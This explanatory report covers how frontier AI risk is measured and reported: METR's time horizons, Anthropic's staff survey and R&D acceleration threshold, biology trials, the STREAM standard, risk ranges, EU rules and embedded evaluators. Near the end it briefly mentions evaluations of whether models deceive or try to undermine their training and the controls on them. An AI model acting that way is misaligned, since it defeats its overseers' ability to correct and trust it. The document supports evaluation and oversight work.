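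METR warned against reading its time horizon figures as hours of ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times on them are more like new hires than experienced staff who know the project. Anyone using the time horizon to estimate how much of a company's research AI could take over would need separate evidence from that company.

### What METR uses now

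METR replaced the saturated tasks on 20 November 2026. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR still uses the time horizon, but has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that depend on judgement.

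In one of these, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

These tasks are closer to real research, which has no answer key, so they probably improve construct validity. But their results are harder to repeat because the grades now depend on people's opinions. The longer tasks have a similar drawback. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialists' work, so METR has to estimate more of the human times.

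### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic faced the same problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous research that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its researchers. It reported that none of them said the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low.

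None of the 16 researchers answered yes, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the share of researchers who would say yes at 17 percent, since 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05. This assumes that Anthropic chose the 16 at random. The limit describes opinions within the company, not the chance that the model could do the job. If the researchers all had the same blind spot, asking a thousand more would not reveal it.

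METR reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it was small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions of this kind. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Leaving that answer out would raise the upper limit to 18 percent, and counting it as a yes would raise it to 26 percent. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously long before it could replace a researcher.

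METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on nobody having publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. The second piece of evidence could not have justified the decision to release the model, because it did not exist yet. METR later wrote an updated review to match the revisions it expected Anthropic to make, but it recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

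Surveying staff is a reasonable provisional method, because people who use a model every day notice failures that tests miss. METR recommended a larger sample, better framing and finer-grained answers. Anthropic could also check the method by asking the same researchers to predict something measurable, such as how many of next month's tasks the model will finish without help.

By July 2026, Anthropic had a different kind of threshold, based on results instead of opinions. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it when Anthropic's overall progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. The threshold also covers the partial speed-up that METR said the earlier argument had missed.

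METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. That interval is consistent both with Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and with the view of Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and thinks that Anthropic already has.

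The assessment draws on much better evidence than 16 survey responses, but outsiders cannot repeat it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Checking biology benchmarks with trials

Biology benchmarks are at an earlier stage of the cycle. Companies used to cite models' below-expert scores as a reason to think the risk was low. Models now outscore experts on most of these benchmarks, but nobody has an equally quick replacement. Active Site's trial found no significant benefit for novices on the core laboratory tasks, showing that a model can outscore experts on a test without greatly helping beginners do the work.

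That doesn't prove that the benchmarks exaggerate the danger. The trial organiser who wrote for METR points out that participants may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Either delay could make a trial understate what the model would contribute in the real world.

The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months to check companies' quick tests. If constant evidence were ever needed, the organiser suggests that researchers could instead run one continuous trial, adding new participants as new models came out. Active Site's trial has already supplied a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts used to disagree about.

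Each trial would help researchers interpret benchmark scores. Suppose trials find that models scoring 45 percent on a virology test give novices no clear benefit, while models scoring 70 percent raise their success rate by 15 percentage points. A company whose new model scores 60 percent could then roughly estimate how much it would help novices. The company could say much less about a model that scores 90 percent, because no trial has tested one.

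The evidence would build up slowly, because two trials a year would provide only six results in three years. Even if the correlation between benchmark scores and uplift across those trials were 0.8, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98. Testing several models in each trial, each with its own group, would provide results faster.

### When to switch

Replacing a method too early breaks the time series. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's under version 1.0 of METR's method and 1.5 times under version 1.1. If METR had changed versions after measuring GPT-5 and had not rescored it, it would have compared GPT-5's 138 minutes under the old version with Claude Opus 4.5's 320 under the new one and reported a 2.3-fold increase. An early replacement may also be worse than the existing method, as Yang and colleagues' program would have been if it had replaced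 human reviewers. It may also not stay useful for long, as with a set of long tasks that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, which seems to have become partly saturated during development.

Replacing a method too late gives false reassurance. About nine months passed between METR's report that its tasks were nearly saturated and the release of the new ones. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they more than quadrupled in that time. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours limited the false reassurance, because readers knew not to treat 16 hours as a ceiling on what models could do.

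Evaluators therefore have to start building a replacement well before they need it. At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. If a new set of tasks takes a year to build and has to last another year, its hardest tasks must be about 48 times as long as those models can do when the work begins. For models with a five-hour horizon, that means tasks of about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

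As soon as models saturate a test, a company can stop citing it as evidence of safety, but keep running it to preserve the time series and to notice if an update makes a model worse. If no replacement is ready, the company can record the risk as unmeasured under MEASURE 1.1. When a release decision depends on the result, switching tests too early is usually a smaller mistake than switching too late, because evaluators can repair most of a broken time series by rescoring older models, but a company cannot always undo a release.

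## Reporting a measurement to those who decide

The people who decide whether to release a model have rarely run the tests themselves. Executives, regulators and customers depend on a written report, and a careful measurement is of little use to them if the report omits what they need to interpret it. Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting clinical trials, called CONSORT, since the 1990s, but AI developers have no shared equivalent.

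### What a usable report contains

A reader needs at least seven pieces of information, shown here for an invented virology test:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Construct | Ability to help a novice work out why a virology experiment failed |
| Method | 200 multiple-choice questions, with answers checked by two virologists |
| Elicitation effort | Safeguards off; two people spent a week improving prompts on separate questions |
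| Result | 45 percent correct (95 percent interval 38 to 52) |
| Reference point | 80 virologists with internet access averaged 38 percent (35 to 41) |
| Untested risks | Whether novices can act on the answers; advice based on photographs; other languages |
| What would have changed the conclusion | The conclusion is that the test cannot rule out expert-level help. An interval entirely below the virologists' average would have changed it |

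The last row is the easiest to leave out. Suppose a developer would call a model safe if it scored 30 percent on a test, but would call the test unrealistic if the model scored 70 percent. No score could have changed the developer's mind, so the test contributed nothing to the decision.

For full credit, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to give the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and to state whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's examples, an invented developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had the ability, and would lead to more tests. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping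 someone in a laboratory, so a model that fails the test is unlikely to be able to help, but one that passes may still be unable to.

### Checking developers' reports

STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat, test construction, elicitation, results, reference points and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so readers don't have to search for it in a benchmark's original paper. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its confirmation in the report.

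*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports, often called system cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

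Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned the conclusion.

Some omissions change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests that o3 was no better. On the harder version recommended by the test's designers, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version may have been close to saturation, and OpenAI's report did not warn readers.

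Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. But this comparison was also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had.

Practice has improved a little since then. For its 2026 trial of virus-recovery procedures written with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a threshold for a notable result, and readers could see that the result fell well short of it. STREAM's first version doesn't cover experiments with people, but the same question applies to them. Still, readers can't tell from the word "notable" what Anthropic would have done if the trial's result had crossed the threshold.

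A high STREAM score shows only that outsiders have enough information to judge a test, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if it is described honestly.

### Uncertainty outside the interval

The interval in a report normally covers only sampling uncertainty. Evaluators can express some of the remaining uncertainty as a range of probabilities. Instead of reporting a 40 percent chance that a model gives false information, they might report a chance of between 25 and 50 percent. This means they think false information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads in one toss.

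People who report an estimate can also rate the strength of the knowledge behind it. The risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed a scheme for this in 2009. In their scheme, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the processes involved are well understood. It is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the processes are poorly understood. Cases in between are rated moderate.

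The rating matters because the same number can justify different responses. A failure rate of 1 percent might come from 10,000 observed conversations or from five experts' guesses. If it comes from guesses, it may be worth delaying a decision to gather evidence. In the outbreak calculation at the start, an evaluator might have strong knowledge of how often the model refuses and weak knowledge of how many attackers have a laboratory. Rating each input separately would show a decision-maker which inputs make the result unreliable.

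Even a careful study will get a weak rating if nobody has data on its subject, so the rating is not a criticism of the evaluators. A sloppy study may avoid a weak rating if its subject is well understood.

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to language models that rank job applicants' résumés. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers put names suggesting different races and genders on equally good résumés. They measured harm by *disparate impact*, the selection rate of the less-selected group divided by that of the more-selected group. If a model picks 20 Black men and 30 white men from groups of equal size, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67.

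For one model, GritLM, the average ratio was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval of only 0.759 to 0.768. Sampling uncertainty was therefore tiny. But how often the model discriminated depended on the definition:

| Ratio that counts as discrimination | Share of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8, a traditional legal rule of thumb | 55.4% | 54.1 to 56.7% |
| Below 0.67, roughly where the gap becomes statistically significant with 50 selections | 20.7% | 19.7 to 21.8% |

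Wilson and colleagues combine the two rows into a statement that the chance of harm is between 19.67 and 56.70 percent. They rate the knowledge behind this range as weak because the experiment greatly simplified real hiring and had no human reviewers.

The combined range represents the uncertainty much better than either interval alone, but it mixes uncertainty from limited data with uncertainty about what counts as discrimination. More data would narrow it only slightly, to about 21 to 55 percent, because the rows measure different things. Reporting the rows separately makes it clear that someone has to decide what counts as discrimination. The decimals are also misleading because the estimate rests on weak knowledge.

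They also propose a one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that lists the activity, the possible harm, its severity, the sampling uncertainty, the strength of knowledge and an overall rating. The example card rates GritLM "very high risk" based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. A reader who sees only the overall rating cannot tell whether to fix the model or study it further. Nobody has yet tested whether the card helps people decide, as its designers acknowledge. Still, it would improve on common practice. Of the 28 sets of results they reviewed on the fairness of hiring tools, 21 had no measure of variability.

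### Which end of the range?

Suppose evaluators estimate that a model has a 0.1 to 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. Their best estimate is 0.5 percent, and the company tolerates a risk of up to 1 percent.

| Figure compared with the tolerance | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.1% | Passes |
| Best estimate | 0.5% | Passes |
| Midpoint | 1.05% | Narrowly fails |
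| Upper bound | 2% | Fails |

The evidence is the same in every row. The choice of row depends on which mistake would be worse, and statistics can't settle that. A company that uses the upper bound will sometimes hold back a model that was within the limit, while one that uses the best estimate will sometimes release a model that was over it. The best estimate is good enough if the harm is minor, but many people would want the upper bound for a catastrophe.

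The midpoint is the weakest choice because it depends on the scale. The midpoint between 0.1 and 2 percent is 1.05 percent on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is 0.45 percent, which passes.

Two other figures may help: the average over the whole range and the chance that the true figure is above 1 percent. If the range is a 90 percent credible interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.7 percent and the chance is about 19 percent. The average is the relevant figure for someone who trusts the range and cares only about the overall chance of a catastrophe. Executives may find it easier to decide whether to accept a one-in-five chance of exceeding their own limit than to choose between bounds.

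They should choose before they see the estimate, or whoever wants the release will favour whichever row passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that in established risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before any analysis. They should also record whether the tolerance already includes a safety margin. If the company's real limit was 2 percent and it halved that to be safe, also using the upper bound would add a second, unintended margin.

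Evaluators should report both the range and the best estimate. If they report only a single figure, such as "0.5 percent", they choose which figure to use instead of leaving that choice to the decision-makers.

### Risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that all three terms are open to interpretation.

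A company could truthfully report very different probabilities of harm depending on how it defines the event. If each conversation with its chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and people have 10 million conversations with it a year, the chance that at least one causes harm that year is over 99.99 percent.

If a company takes the observed frequency of a harm as its probability, a harm it has not observed counts as zero risk, which rewards companies for collecting little data. Using an upper bound on the probability reverses this incentive, because the bound falls as trials without harm accumulate. The Act's definition of risk doesn't specify which estimate to use. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious assessor could use an upper bound, while someone keen to avoid unnecessary regulation could use a lower bound.

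Severity is hard to measure because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. An EU court has awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but no one has a price for damage to democracy. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms instead of pricing them.

The obvious way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose system A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing €1 million in damage, and system B has a 50 percent chance of doing €400. The expected damage is €100 for A and €200 for B, so B looks worse. A severity-first regulator would look at A first, because its possible damage is greater, and only then ask how likely that damage is. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implies this order. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, without requiring anyone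 to show that harm is likely.

These ambiguities matter because companies do much of the assessment themselves. A company can avoid the stricter rules for a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses by finding that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk category. The European Commission has not published a calculation method that would prevent this. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would let a regulator see when the category depends on the interpretation chosen.

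The EU is more specific about the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, model evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can use numbers, bands or words. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they must justify accepting the remaining risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. That description is similar to the last item in the table of report contents, which none of the three 2025 system cards included.

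### Tolerances in developers' own frameworks

Decision-makers will struggle to use a numerical risk estimate if the level of risk they tolerate is described only in words. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

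None of the twelve developers gives a tolerance that combines probability with severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't give the probability it would accept, so nobody could compare the 0.1 to 2 percent in the example with its policy. No developer sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent.

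A few capability thresholds have numbers. A model reaches one of OpenAI's if it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, by contrast, is "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm "at severe scale". Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell when a model is getting close to one.

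Developers have a reason to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable". SaferAI also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

SaferAI's percentages depend on its researchers' judgement, and it had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. The scores cover what companies promise in these documents, which may be more or less than they do. They also leave out the new version of Anthropic's policy from February 2026. But a company that took the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, three times the median, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

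### Independent reviewers and what they can publish

However complete a report is, its readers have to trust that the company described the tests fairly. In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

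A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

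The arrangements differ in what the reviewers may tell the public:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| What the company can do | Require some redactions, but not veto a report | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| What reviewers can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | At least for Apollo Research, the conditions and limitations of the work |

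Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto. But redactions can make a report much less useful to outsiders. In the October assessment of Anthropic's research, they removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table lets readers see which conclusions rest on published evidence and which on trust in METR. Without one, outsiders could not tell a conclusion with no good evidence from one whose evidence was secret.

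Delaying a critical report on a model can do more damage than redacting it, because the company may release the model before customers and regulators get the warning.

Critics say OpenAI has offered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

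Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes. Reviewers are also not fully independent while developers choose them and set the terms. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which would remove one conflict of interest. But a reviewer who hopes to be invited to assess the next model still has a reason to be lenient, so a report should state who chose the reviewers, who paid them, and who could end the arrangement.
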